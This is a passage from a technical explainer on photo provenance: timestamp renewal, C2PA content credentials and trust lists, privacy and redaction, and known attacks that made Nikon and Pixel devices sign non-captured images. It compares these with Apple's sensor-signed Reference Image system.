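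Google's stated purpose is to keep the credentials on an offline photograph valid after the signing certificate expires. This is a more modest goal than proving when something happened, and an error of a few minutes hardly matters for it.

The on-device clock gives an exact time, but no outside source confirms it. Buchanan is "highly sceptical" of the clock but had not tested it, so this is only an expert's suspicion. Apple criticises earlier systems for taking the time from the phone's general operating system, but that criticism doesn't apply to the Pixel 10, whose clock is isolated from Android.

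An owner who broke into a Pixel's secure hardware could probably give a picture any date. An iPhone owner who did the same might manage to attach a recent token to an old picture, but couldn't obtain a token from last week for a picture made today, provided that the second token covers a hash of the picture, as an RFC 3161 token would. In that case, Apple's outside service adds little protection for an insurer worried about old photographs, but a good deal for a court worried about backdated evidence.

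### Renewing old timestamps

A timestamp can lose its value while the data is still needed, because the authority's certificate may expire, computers may become fast enough to break its key, or researchers may find a weakness in the hash function. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), the internet standard RFC 4998, notes that some archives must keep signed data for 30 years or more. It describes how to put a new timestamp over the old one while the old one is still sound.

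The work needed to renew a timestamp depends on what is about to fail. For example, a hospital might put a million scans in a hash tree in 2026 and have an authority timestamp the root. If the authority's certificate is due to expire in 2034, the hospital can hash the old token and have it stamped again under a new certificate, which takes one request and doesn't require opening any scans.

If the hash function in the tree begins to look weak in 2041, the hospital has to build a new tree, not just add a new timestamp to the token. To do that, it has to read every scan, hash it with a stronger function, and combine the result with a hash of all the earlier timestamps for that scan. At 100 megabytes per scan, that means reading 100 terabytes.

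In 1991, Haber and Stornetta mistakenly proposed renewing a timestamp certificate without the document. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. Once somebody can make a second document with the same hash as the first, the old certificate fits both, and so does any renewal that covers only the certificate. A renewal that also covers the document, using a sound hash function, fits only the original.

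Someone who checks a scan in 2050 verifies every timestamp in the series. The 2026 timestamp must have been valid when the hospital renewed it in 2034, and the 2034 timestamp must have been valid at the next renewal in 2041. Only the newest timestamp has to be valid on the day of the check.

A missed renewal deadline cannot be fixed later. If criminals can forge the authority's 2026 signatures by 2034 and the hospital renews in 2035, the new timestamp proves only that the old token existed in 2035, when it could already have been a forgery. Somebody at the archive therefore has to follow news about cryptography for as long as the evidence matters.

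The archive also has to keep every file exactly as it was. The hashes are computed from the file's bits, so converting the scans to a newer image format breaks the proof even if every pixel looks the same. Encrypted archives have the same problem when their encryption becomes outdated. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary service might re-encrypt the data and vouch for the result, which would mean trusting the notary as well.

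## What do content credentials record, and who vouches for them?

Content credentials put hashes, certificates and timestamps into a single record that accompanies a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) released version 1.0 of its standard in December 2021. Version 2.3, from December 2025, covers photographs, video, sound, documents and fonts. Version 2.4, released since then, has the same basic design.

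### Inside a manifest

A manifest contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as "a camera created this picture" or "a program cropped it". The claim lists the assertions, and the signature makes changes to that list detectable.

C2PA defines 20 standard assertions, and companies can add their own. Two of the standard assertions are required. One lists the actions that the signer says took place, and the other, called a hard binding, holds a hash that ties the manifest to the file.

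The signer signs only the claim, but the claim includes a hash of every assertion. If someone changes an assertion from "cropped" to "colour-corrected", it no longer matches its hash in the claim. Replacing that hash with the new one would invalidate the signature.

The claim also separates assertions that the signer created from those it gathered, and the signer vouches only for the first group. A caption that the photographer typed would be a gathered assertion. Cameras have long written GPS coordinates into a photograph's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest. The hard binding can protect those coordinates from later changes, but the signer doesn't vouch for them unless it copies them into an assertion it creates. An insurer's software that relies on a photograph's location should therefore read it from that assertion.

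The manifest contains a hash of the file and usually sits inside that same file, so adding it would change the hash. The signing program therefore reserves a space for the manifest, hashes everything outside that space, and then inserts the manifest. The hash doesn't protect anything in the reserved space, so the specification recommends leaving only one such space where possible, to make it harder to insert extra data.

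Even saving a picture at a slightly lower quality breaks the hard binding, so C2PA also allows soft bindings, such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. These can survive resizing and compression, and a checker can use them to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. But a soft binding that survives harmless changes may also survive harmful ones, and the specification forbids using one in place of a hard binding.

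### One photograph, three signatures

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera writes a manifest with the action "created", its own model name, the time and place, a thumbnail and the hash of the picture. It signs the claim with its private key. If the camera is online, it also gets a timestamp token for the signature. Otherwise another program can add a token later, as long as the camera's certificate hasn't expired.

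The photographer crops out a woman who doesn't want to appear in the picture. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, then writes a second one that records the actions "opened" and "cropped" and the hash of the cropped picture. The new manifest also lists the original photograph as an ingredient, C2PA's term for a file used to make another. The program copies the camera's manifest into the new file and signs the new claim with its own key, without a signature from the photographer.

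An ingredient can be a parent, a component or an input. The uncropped photograph is the parent of the cropped one. A clip in a longer film is a component, and a prompt given to an image generator is an input. A checker can follow these references to build something like a family tree for the file.

The newspaper's publishing system then adds a third manifest. If it doesn't change the picture, it can use a shorter form called an update manifest, which records the action "published" and relies on the editing program's hash. If it shrinks the picture for the website, it has to write a full manifest with a new hash.

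| Step | Whose key signs | What the new manifest adds | Picture hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Camera | Created; model, time and place | Whole picture |
| Cropping | Editing program | Opened and cropped; original as parent | Cropped picture |
| Publication | Newspaper's system | Published; cropped file as parent | None of its own |

A reader's software can check all three signatures, but only one picture hash. The camera's hash covers the whole picture, which is no longer in the file. According to the coalition's C2PA explainer, the editing program therefore validates each ingredient when adding it and records the result. The reader has to trust the program's claim that the cropped picture came from the camera's original. A dishonest program could cite a genuine camera manifest as the parent of an unrelated picture. An insurer who wants to check the camera's hash has to ask for the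 uncropped file.

The record is weaker still if the photographer crops the picture with a program that doesn't support content credentials. The camera's hash then no longer matches the file. If the photographer later opens the file in a program that does support them, that program can sign a new manifest, and C2PA treats the signer as having implicitly attested to the crop. This is generous, since the program may have detected only that the file didn't match its old manifest. The program does record the mismatch, so a careful checker can still find the break.

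### Valid and trusted manifests

Checking software sorts manifests into three grades. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid manifest also has a correct signature, made with a certificate that was in date and had not been revoked by its issuer. A trusted manifest is valid, and its certificate traces back to an authority on the checker's list of trusted authorities.

Anybody can produce a valid manifest. A forger can make a certificate in the name of a well-known camera maker and sign a fake picture with it. The hashes and the signature will verify, because nobody has changed the file since the forger signed it. An operator can detect the problem only by checking the certificate against the list of authorities. An operator who accepts every valid manifest learns that the file has not changed since it was signed, but not where it came from.

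The C2PA Trust List names the certificate authorities that may certify cameras and software as signers. C2PA introduced an official list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024, but maintained it internally and unofficially until its conformance programme took over in 2025. C2PA chose not to reuse web browsers' lists because it wanted to control who can issue credentials for media.

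A checker's list of approved authorities can include start and end dates for each entry. If an authority loses its approval on 1 June, the checker can reject signatures made after that day and keep accepting earlier ones. It needs timestamps to tell them apart, because it treats a signature without one as if it were made on the day of the check.

Timestamp authorities have a separate list, so an authority approved to certify cameras isn't automatically approved to certify timestamp services. A certificate for signing timestamps also can't be used to sign manifests.

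Operators can add authorities to either list. C2PA's security guidance also allows a checker built for a fixed set of sources to accept only the authorities for those sources. For example, a factory with 200 inspection cameras could certify them itself and reject pictures from any other camera, even genuine pictures. For an AI system with known suppliers, this is simpler and probably safer than trusting every authority on a public list.

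### Conformance and assurance levels

The conformance programme decides which products can get certificates from the approved authorities. It covers products that create or check credentials, as well as the authorities. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes the process in *C2PA conformance program*. An applicant signs a legal agreement, supplies diagrams and documents about the product's security, and answers questions from the programme's staff. C2PA then adds successful products to a public list.

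Products that create credentials receive one of two assurance levels. The level indicates how confident a checker can be that the product signed only what it was supposed to. The requirements cover the private key, the part of the device that makes the manifest, and the route the picture and assertions take to reach that part.

Level 2, the higher level, requires hardware-backed protection, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach it. Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos* explains that a security chip in the phone stores the keys and resists attempts to extract them. The hardware also produces a signed report, called an attestation, to show that the phone is genuine and runs an approved camera app. In September 2025, Google said that mobile apps could reach Level 2 only on Android.

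The authority writes the level into the signing certificate, so a checker can read it from the file. An individual device can have a lower level than its model's maximum. C2PA's white paper explains that the authority considers both the product's design and how secure the particular installation is when it issues the certificate.

The certificate describes the device on the day it was tested. If the owner compromises the phone's security a week later, its existing certificate still shows Level 2 until it expires or the authority revokes it. Short-lived certificates reduce this risk because the phone must keep passing the test to get new ones.

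C2PA calls the programme "transparent and unbiased", and the public list makes it easy to see which products have passed. But much of the evidence comes from the applicants, and some of the companies that sell signing cameras also help run the coalition, including Sony, which is a co-chair. A place on the list is good evidence that a product follows the format correctly, but weaker evidence that a determined owner can't misuse the product.

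### What the standard leaves unprotected

C2PA does not protect against someone removing the manifest entirely. A soft binding may help recover it, but only if someone created that binding and stored a copy of the manifest beforehand. The coalition's explainer gives "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust a file without credentials, since signing is optional.

The security guidance also excludes attacks that bypass the protections of other technology. If an intruder exploits a flaw to take over a web browser and display a false result, C2PA considers that the browser's problem. This limit is reasonable for a standard, but an operator has to protect the whole system, because even a perfect manifest is of little use if an intruder controls the computer that checks it.

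C2PA also acknowledges the analog hole, with the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television.

### Can credentials expose the photographer?

If a camera signs every picture with the same key, its pictures can be linked to each other. Say an activist posts pictures of a protest anonymously and sells landscape photographs under her own name. If she used the same camera for both, anyone can connect her to the protest by comparing the certificates, even if the camera never recorded her name.

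The coalition's main answer is that its core standard doesn't deal with personal identity. Version 2.0 removed the features for naming people in a manifest. A person or organisation that wants credit for a picture can use a separate extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, to sign selected assertions by name with their own key. C2PA's security guidance also permits pseudonyms.

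This lets people withhold their names, but others can still link pictures signed with the same key. C2PA's guidance says the standard doesn't guarantee the confidentiality of personal information, so privacy depends largely on the device maker. Google's Pixel 10 uses each key only once, along with anonymous attestation, which lets the phone prove it is genuine without identifying itself. Google says nobody can use the certificates to link one picture to another or to the person who took it.

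One-time keys make forgeries harder to investigate. If a Pixel signs a fake, an investigator can't use the fake's certificate to find other pictures from that phone. With a conventional camera, they could look for pictures signed with the same key. A maker must choose between protecting the activist and making a dishonest owner easier to trace. For a phone that millions of people carry, Google's choice to protect the activist seems right. For the factory's 200 cameras, where there is no privacy to protect, a fixed key is better.

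The manifest can also compromise people's privacy. The photographer of the flooded street cropped out the woman in the doorway, but the editing program copied the camera's original manifest into the new file, and the thumbnail in that manifest still shows her.

C2PA deals with this through redaction. When the program writes the second manifest, it can delete the thumbnail or the location from the first. The camera's signature still verifies, because it covers only the claim, which contains the hash of the deleted assertion. The new claim lists what the program removed, so a checker can distinguish a redaction from tampering. C2PA forbids redacting the list of actions or the hard binding.

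The hash left behind could reveal the deleted assertion. If the assertion was a name, someone could hash likely names until one matched. The specification allows the signer to add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it. If the program deletes those bytes along with the name, guessing the name this way becomes infeasible.

In one of C2PA's examples, a human-rights defender films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which redacts the defender's details before passing it on. The organisation must remember to redact them, and it still receives the unredacted file. Somebody in danger would be safer with a camera that never recorded the details.

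Manifests can also put viewers at risk, because a manifest can refer to data on a remote server, and software that fetches the data reveals the viewer's internet address to whoever runs the server. C2PA's guidance warns that this could endanger people in countries that prosecute those who view certain material. The validation procedure therefore makes fetching the data optional.

### Which cameras and phones sign pictures

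Support among camera makers is growing but uneven. The table shows support as of early December 2026, based mainly on Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

| Maker | Signing at capture |
|---|---|
| Sony | Ten models, with a paid licence |
| Leica | Built into several cameras |
| Canon | For news organisations, since May 2026 |
| Nikon | Suspended in 2025 after a security flaw |
| Fujifilm, Panasonic | Support the standard, but have released nothing |
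| Google | Every photo from the Pixel 10's own camera app |
| Apple | Optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, outside C2PA |

Apple's mode relies on Apple's own signature instead of C2PA's list (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). A pipeline that accepts signed pictures from both kinds of phone therefore needs two checking procedures.

Other phone makers have focused their credentials on AI editing. When Samsung introduced credentials with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, the phone attached them to pictures its AI tools had made or changed, not to ordinary photographs. Such credentials can help a checker identify a synthetic picture, but they don't help an owner prove that a photograph came from the camera.

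Sony has offered signing to news organisations since 2023, beginning with field trials, and opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The licence costs $24.99 a year in the United States. It works on ten cameras, from the Alpha 7 IV to the Alpha 1 II, and covers still pictures in JPEG and ARW, Sony's raw format. News organisations have been able to verify video since March 2026, but Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* excludes video for individuals.

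Photographers can also get Camera Verify reports, web pages that show how a picture was taken and edited. A report can include the result of a depth check, which is meant to detect photographs of flat screens. The free plan includes one report a month and the basic plan 30 for $7.99. A photographer on the basic plan would pay about $121 a year in all, before tax. These reports are meant for editors and clients, whereas an automated pipeline would more likely check the signature in the file.

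The two business models will probably lead to very different rates of use. Pixel phones sign pictures automatically, while Sony's customers must own the right camera, buy a licence, install it and renew it each year, so many of them will presumably never sign a picture. All the products in the table are made for photography, so an operator whose AI system reads hospital scans or images from vehicle cameras can't assume that its suppliers offer anything similar.

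### Platforms and the law

Social platforms have been slower to show content credentials than some cameras have been to create them. In May 2024, LinkedIn began marking pictures that carry credentials, and TikTok began using credentials to label AI-generated videos. In October 2024, YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label for some signed recordings. Despite these announcements, viewers may not see a label. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

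California's AB 853 will require large online platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and let users see what it shows about a file's origin, starting on 1 January 2027. Platforms also may not knowingly strip this data. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

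California law will require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users embed a hidden disclosure in everything a device records, and to turn this option on by default. The requirement covers devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. The disclosure gives the maker, the device and the time. The law treats data that could identify a user as a separate category, so platforms don't have to display the photographer's name. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI, but it doesn't require camera makers to mark recordings.

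AB 853 requires whatever is technically feasible and follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. It doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. The law also sets no assurance level, so a maker could apparently comply with a device that protects its key badly. It doesn't cover models already on sale before 2028. Many people keep a camera for ten years, so a service that accepts pictures from the public will have to deal with unsigned ones well into the 2030s.

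## Can a camera be made to sign a picture it never took?

A signature makes a photograph better evidence only if the camera signs only pictures it took. A photographer and a security researcher have separately shown that a Nikon camera and Google's Pixel phones could sign images that their sensors never recorded. Neither stole a key or broke the signature's mathematics. Criminals have exploited a similar weakness in identity-checking apps by supplying a prepared video in place of the camera's picture.

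### The software between the sensor and the key

Most signing cameras make and sign the manifest only after the picture has passed from the sensor to the image processor, into memory and, on a phone, through an app. Software along the way changes the picture for good reasons, such as removing noise or merging several exposures. A program then hashes whatever is in memory and passes the hash to the hardware that holds the private key.

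With SHA-256, the signing hardware receives only a 32-byte hash, which doesn't show whether the picture came from the sensor, a memory card or an image generator. Suppose a driver photographs a small dent for an insurance claim, and altered software on the phone replaces the photograph with a generated picture of a wrecked car just before the hash is computed. The phone signs the generated picture. The insurer's software finds a valid signature, a trusted certificate and a recent timestamp, and accepts the claim.

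The maker therefore has to protect both the key and every program that can change the picture before it is hashed, since an attacker who can misuse the key doesn't need to copy it. On a phone, those programs include much of the operating system. The Microsoft study found that most platforms are weaker on this point.

### Nikon's multiple-exposure flaw

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign another camera's picture, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one photograph. The camera accepted a stored picture as one of the frames without checking whether that picture had credentials, then signed the blend as its own photograph.

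Horshack's first example showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" in red letters. Everything visible came from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate, yet the picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. In the following weeks, he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, this was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so a detector that looks for photographs of screens would have found nothing.

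The camera's cryptography worked correctly. Nikon had built a feature that let outside data into a picture, and the signing program signed the result like any other photograph. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should either reject unsigned frames in multiple-exposure mode or leave multiple exposures unsigned. The second option is simpler and probably safer. Cameras have other features that read stored pictures, and a maker that signs only ordinary captures doesn't have to find the flaws in each of those features to avoid signing altered pictures.

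Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It later revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch and told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. If an honest photographer had signed 400 genuine pictures of a flood in the first week, all 400 now had the same status as the pug picture. Timestamps couldn't show which signatures were safe, because the flaw had been there since the first day.

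Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures. Nikon's online service would remove the certificate the next time the camera connected.

The revocation also had less effect than it should have. The available checking tools could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but they didn't do so by default, so Horshack's fakes still passed. An operator who relied on the default settings would have kept accepting the pug as a photograph. The fakes failed when Horshack forced the lookup, and he asked the developers of one open-source tool to make it the default. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could, which seems fair about its response but not about its testing before the launch.

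### Google's Pixel and the compromised phone

Nikon had made a design mistake in a product that was officially still in beta. Google's Pixel was a harder target, with a separate security chip and the higher of C2PA's two assurance levels. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated picture whose credentials identify it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. Buchanan also posted a video that no camera had captured, and YouTube labelled it "captured with a camera".

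The signing key never leaves the security chip, which on newer Pixels is the Titan M2. But the chip relies on the operating system to identify the app requesting a signature, so someone who has taken over the operating system can pose as the camera app and have the chip sign any data.

Google tries to prevent this by issuing certificates only to phones that pass attestation. The phone's hardware reports whether the phone started with approved software and which security updates it has. A phone fails if its owner has installed a modified operating system in the ordinary way. But if the owner breaks into the approved system while it is running, the report stays the same because it only covers what happened before the break-in, so Google's servers issue certificates to the compromised phone.

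The test still works if Google repairs each flaw quickly and refuses certificates to phones without the repair. Buchanan gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. When he wrote, a published attack worked on fully updated Pixels and took little skill to use. Governments and forensic companies also collect unpublished flaws. Some cheap attacks interfere directly with the phone's electronics, so updates don't stop them.

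Buchanan concludes that nobody can realistically repair C2PA on Android. This is probably close to the truth for phones that people already own, but it goes a little too far. His original hardware attack stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update switched on an extra protection, so makers can at least make such attacks harder.

Buchanan names the Pixel 8a and 9a as the phones he tested with the published attack. He doesn't name the Pixel 10, which introduced credentials for every photograph. However, Google says the Pixel 10's credentials rely partly on the Titan M2 chip and Android's hardware-backed security, and Buchanan objects to that design rather than to a particular model.

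YouTube's label disappeared from the video on the day Buchanan published, presumably because someone at Google removed it by hand. Buchanan substituted another video. He says he had reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have answered his technical argument in public. C2PA could point to its security guidance, which excludes attacks that bypass the protections of other technology, but that would be a weak answer because C2PA's own programme assessed the app and gave it the higher level.

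One compromised phone can sign fake pictures for any number of people, so an insurer can't estimate the risk from the demonstrated attack by counting the customers who are able to compromise a phone. The Pixel's one-time keys would also stop anyone who caught one of these forgeries from tracing the rest. The attack is less of a concern for casual fraud, because few people would break into their own phone to fake a photograph. A driver who exaggerates a dent is more likely to give up, or to find an insurer that accepts unsigned pictures.

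### False feeds in identity checks

Banks and other services often let new customers prove their identity with a phone. The customer photographs an identity document and then records their own face, and an AI system compares the two. To rule out a printed photograph, the app may run a liveness check, which asks the customer to blink or turn their head.

An app gets its picture through the operating system rather than directly from the sensor, and it accepts whatever arrives. This allows software to act as a camera, for example to replace the background in a video meeting. In identity fraud, an attacker can use the same arrangement to substitute a prepared or generated video for the customer's face, which is called an injection attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a mask or a picture in front of a genuine camera, leaving the path from the sensor to the app intact.

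In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described a case of this kind, in which two people in Shanghai bought portraits and personal details, turned the portraits into videos of faces that nodded and blinked, and fed these to a government face-recognition system through altered phones. They used the identities to run a shell company that issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan, then roughly $76 million. In 2024 the security company Group-IB reported that it had helped an Indonesian financial institution find more than 1,100 attempts to get past its face check with deepfakes.

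A liveness check gives little protection if the fraudster can generate the face in real time, because the generated face can look left when the app asks the customer to. Encrypting or signing the recording before it leaves the phone doesn't help either, because the recording already contains the generated face.

A camera's signature can therefore help a service such as ID.me only if the device signs the picture before the fraudster replaces it. If the app signs what the operating system gives it, it will sign the deepfake too. Services can also test whether the phone is compromised, but on Android they would be relying on the same attestation that failed to detect Buchanan's break-in.

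### Moving the key into the sensor

The engineering solution is to put a signing key in the sensor chip itself. All three kinds of false picture would then lack the right signature, because none of them came from the sensor. Nikon's stored frame came from a memory card, Buchanan's picture from the phone's operating system, and the false faces from a program.

Hashing all the data takes some work on a small chip. A sensor with 12 million light-sensitive cells that records 12 bits from each produces 18 megabytes per picture, which is manageable for a still photograph. At 30 frames a second, the sensor has to hash 540 megabytes every second, and the extra circuits need power and give off heat, which can add noise to the picture. The signature covers only the short hash. With a hash tree, the sensor could sign all 30 frames at once, but the receiver might then wait up to a second for the signature,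 which is too long for a moving car.

The greater difficulty is that people and most AI models can't use the raw mosaic that the sensor signs. Somebody has to turn it into a colour picture without losing the signature's protection.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a prototype chip that signs data in the sensor. Apple has brought the idea closer to everyday use by putting it in a phone and adding a way to process the signed data. Apple Reference Image splits the work between the phone and Apple's servers. Apple explicitly rejects the simpler options of signing raw data that nobody can view or signing only after processing is finished.

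### How the iPhone makes a digital negative

Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, as Gregory explains. The private key stays in the sensor, and Apple certifies only the public key. The factory also records which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, the phone's isolated security processor.

When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state, using a secure boot that runs only software the chip's maker has approved. The sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, and the mode prevents even the sensor's own firmware from changing them first. The phone's operating system can store or forward the signed image, but if it changes even one bit, the signature no longer matches.

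Some information about a photograph, such as the focal length and the edges of the digital zoom, comes from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these values, which can't alter the pixels. The phone adds the two timestamps that bound the time of capture. It stores all of this in DNG, a widely used raw format, as what Apple calls a digital negative, alongside an ordinary photograph that the owner can edit.

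Three different keys therefore sign parts of the record before anyone sees a finished reference image:

| Signer | What it signs | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | Raw pixels and the sensor's own settings | Immediately after capture |
| Secure Enclave | Values from outside the sensor, such as focal length | On the phone |
| Apple's signing service | The finished picture | After processing on Apple's servers |

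If the driver with the dented car had used this mode, altered software on the phone could still have sent the insurer a picture of a wreck, but it couldn't have obtained the sensor's signature for it. An iPhone's operating system can realistically be compromised. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) describes a break-in that worked even after an update to iOS 27.2 and with the phone's strictest security setting on. Apple's design accounts for such break-ins, which is its main advantage over the Pixel's.

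### How Apple's servers develop the negative

A digital negative can stay on the phone for as long as the owner likes. If the owner wants a viewable reference image, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The servers verify the signatures and check that the sensor and the Secure Enclave came from the same phone. A neural network then estimates whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of real output from Apple's sensors.

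Once the data passes these checks, the servers turn the mosaic into a colour picture, adjust its tones and compress it to a JPEG, which Apple's signing service signs. The sensor's signature doesn't match the JPEG, but it doesn't need to, because the servers checked that signature against the raw data and did the rest of the processing themselves.

At this last step, Apple combines RSA, using a 3,072-bit key, with ML-DSA-87, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Apple says it knows of no other company that protects provenance records this way. The extra protection matters much more for a photograph that a court may examine in 30 years than for one that a model will read this afternoon.

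Someone who receives the finished image has to trust that the servers did only what Apple says they did. Apple says outside experts can examine the server software, and it has promised to log every version that runs. That is considerably more open than a closed camera, but Apple keeps the workings of the neural network private. Gregory finds this secrecy defensible because publishing the details would help forgers avoid detection. However, outsiders then can't easily find out how often the network mistakes a genuine photograph for a fake, or a fake for a genuine one.

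The owner can't edit the reference image. If someone removes a person from the ordinary photograph, the person is still visible in the reference image, and a viewer can switch between the two. An insurer needs this, but it is a problem for the photographer of the flooded street, because the woman she cropped out would still be visible in the doorway in the reference image. C2PA's redaction could have deleted the thumbnail that showed the woman. With Apple's system, the safest course would be not to share the reference image.

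### Anonymity and its limits

Apple puts the same kind of signature on every reference image, with no certificate for the individual phone. Apple says an outside observer can't tell whether two reference images came from the same device. So nobody could use the signatures to link the activist's protest pictures to her landscapes. The timestamp requests go through a relay system called Oblivious HTTP, so the timestamp service doesn't receive the phone's internet address.

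Apple presents this as an improvement on C2PA, which it says can create risks for photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person. That criticism is fair for cameras that sign everything with one key, but less so for the Pixel 10, whose one-time keys also prevent outsiders from linking pictures. The more important difference is that Apple can find every reference image from a faulty sensor, because its revocation service keeps a private record connecting each photograph's identification number to a sensor.

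Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but according to Apple's description, the public can't do this. The revocation service could, using the private record. Apple says the service never has access to the pictures and doesn't let the public see the record. Even so, someone who obtained both the record and the activist's published pictures could presumably connect them. InfoQ reports that developers similarly objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

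The photographer has much less protection before the photo is developed. Apple's support pages, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's site, warn that an undeveloped Reference mode photo may include the phone's serial number, and may contain the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in. A source who sends a newspaper the undeveloped file because it looks like stronger evidence could identify their phone and show people they had meant to leave out.

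### Revoking a photograph or a sensor

Apple can revoke one photograph or everything from a particular sensor, so if one iPhone sensor has signed false data, photographs from other iPhones stay valid. Nikon instead invalidated every certificate issued since its service launched.

The final check uses a list stored on the viewer's own device, so the viewer doesn't have to tell Apple which picture they are looking at. The lookup is part of Apple's design, so nobody has to remember to switch it on. But the list can be out of date, so a computer that has been offline for a week may accept a picture that Apple revoked on the second day.

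Apple can also act without catching a specific forgery. The neural network keeps a running score for each sensor, and if a series of photographs drifts too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke them all. This might catch a forger whose individual pictures look acceptable. But the score is probabilistic, and a mistake could do harm. Suppose a war photographer has made 300 reference images over a year when the score flags her sensor. If Apple can't tell when the problem began, it has to choose between leaving possible fakes in circulation and revoking genuine evidence.

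One of Schneier's readers worried that someone might compromise a journalist's phone to discredit the journalist's earlier pictures. No such attack has been publicly reported. It would be harder if Apple could establish when the phone was still uncompromised and revoke only pictures taken after that. The photographer can also keep other evidence, including the original negatives and testimony from witnesses.

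### Depending on one company

Apple makes the sensor, certifies its key, supplies the timestamps, processes the negative, signs the result and decides what to revoke. With C2PA, different organisations can do these jobs, and an operator can choose which certificate authorities to accept. Apple's arrangement has fewer gaps between suppliers for an attacker to exploit, which probably makes it more secure today. It also leaves the operator with no alternative if Apple makes a mistake, changes its terms or ends the service.

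Keeping the negative would reduce this dependence on Apple a little. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos, where it disappears after 30 days unless the owner saves it. The sensor's original signature disappears with it, and the owner then has only Apple's final signature as evidence that the servers checked the original one. A newspaper that expects a legal challenge should save the negative and store it carefully because of the serial number.

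Cryptographers have designed proofs that could remove the need to trust the company that processes the picture. Such a proof shows that a program made only certain permitted changes to a signed original, and a checker can verify it without seeing the original or trusting the computer that edited it. Producing the proof for a full-size photograph takes far more computing than the edit itself, so for now a trusted server is easier for a phone maker.

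The choice of where a camera signs is also separate from the choice of format. A maker could sign in the sensor and record the result in a C2PA manifest, which would let existing C2PA software read at least part of the record. The final signature would still be only as trustworthy as the processing between the sensor and the finished file.

### What Apple's system covers

Reference Image works only with the main camera sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the owner has to switch it on in the settings and then select it in the camera app. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, told Axios in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that widespread adoption would take time because people need a new phone and then have to choose the mode. Because the servers do only basic processing, the reference image may also look duller than an ordinary iPhone photograph,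 which gives casual users little reason to use the feature.

An insurer could ask for a reference image from customers who own the right phone, but it would need another procedure for everyone else. An operator who decides which cameras to buy could require sensors that sign their images, if they were for sale. Apple's sensor comes inside a phone, so it doesn't help a hospital that uses scanners, and a car maker can't fit it behind a windscreen.

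The limits are a particular problem for identity checks, where false feeds have already caused losses. A bank could request a reference image of an identity document, since customers normally photograph documents with the rear camera. But the face check usually uses the front camera and often needs video, and Reference Image supports neither. InfoQ notes that developers questioned whether identity verification was the right use for the system.

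Checking the pictures may also be inconvenient. This requires a device with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27. Gizmodo reports that Apple is providing programming interfaces that let other companies' apps on those systems display reference images, and Gregory mentions a promise of outside viewers. Most AI pipelines run on Linux servers, so until Apple supports Linux, an insurer would apparently have to pass each picture through a Mac before its model could rely on the signature.

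Apple also says it believes no other commercially available system meets its requirements for authenticity, resilience and privacy. This may well be true, but Apple wrote those requirements, and a news agency might have different ones. If it needs video, or wants to check pictures on its own servers, it might prefer a Sony camera, even though the camera signs pictures later.

### How much outside testing has there been?

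As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published a security test of Reference Image. Gregory's favourable assessment draws on a briefing from Apple, and Schneier recommended Apple's report as good reading. Both know the field well, but neither account describes an attempt to break the system. Researchers can start with Apple's server software, which is open to inspection. The sensor will probably be harder to examine because its protections are built into a custom chip.

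Two and a half months without a published break is not much evidence of safety. Horshack needed only days to find Nikon's flaw, but almost a year passed between Google's announcement of the Pixel's higher assurance level and Buchanan's demonstration. An operator who took the first eleven months as proof of safety would have been wrong, perhaps for some time before anyone said so publicly.

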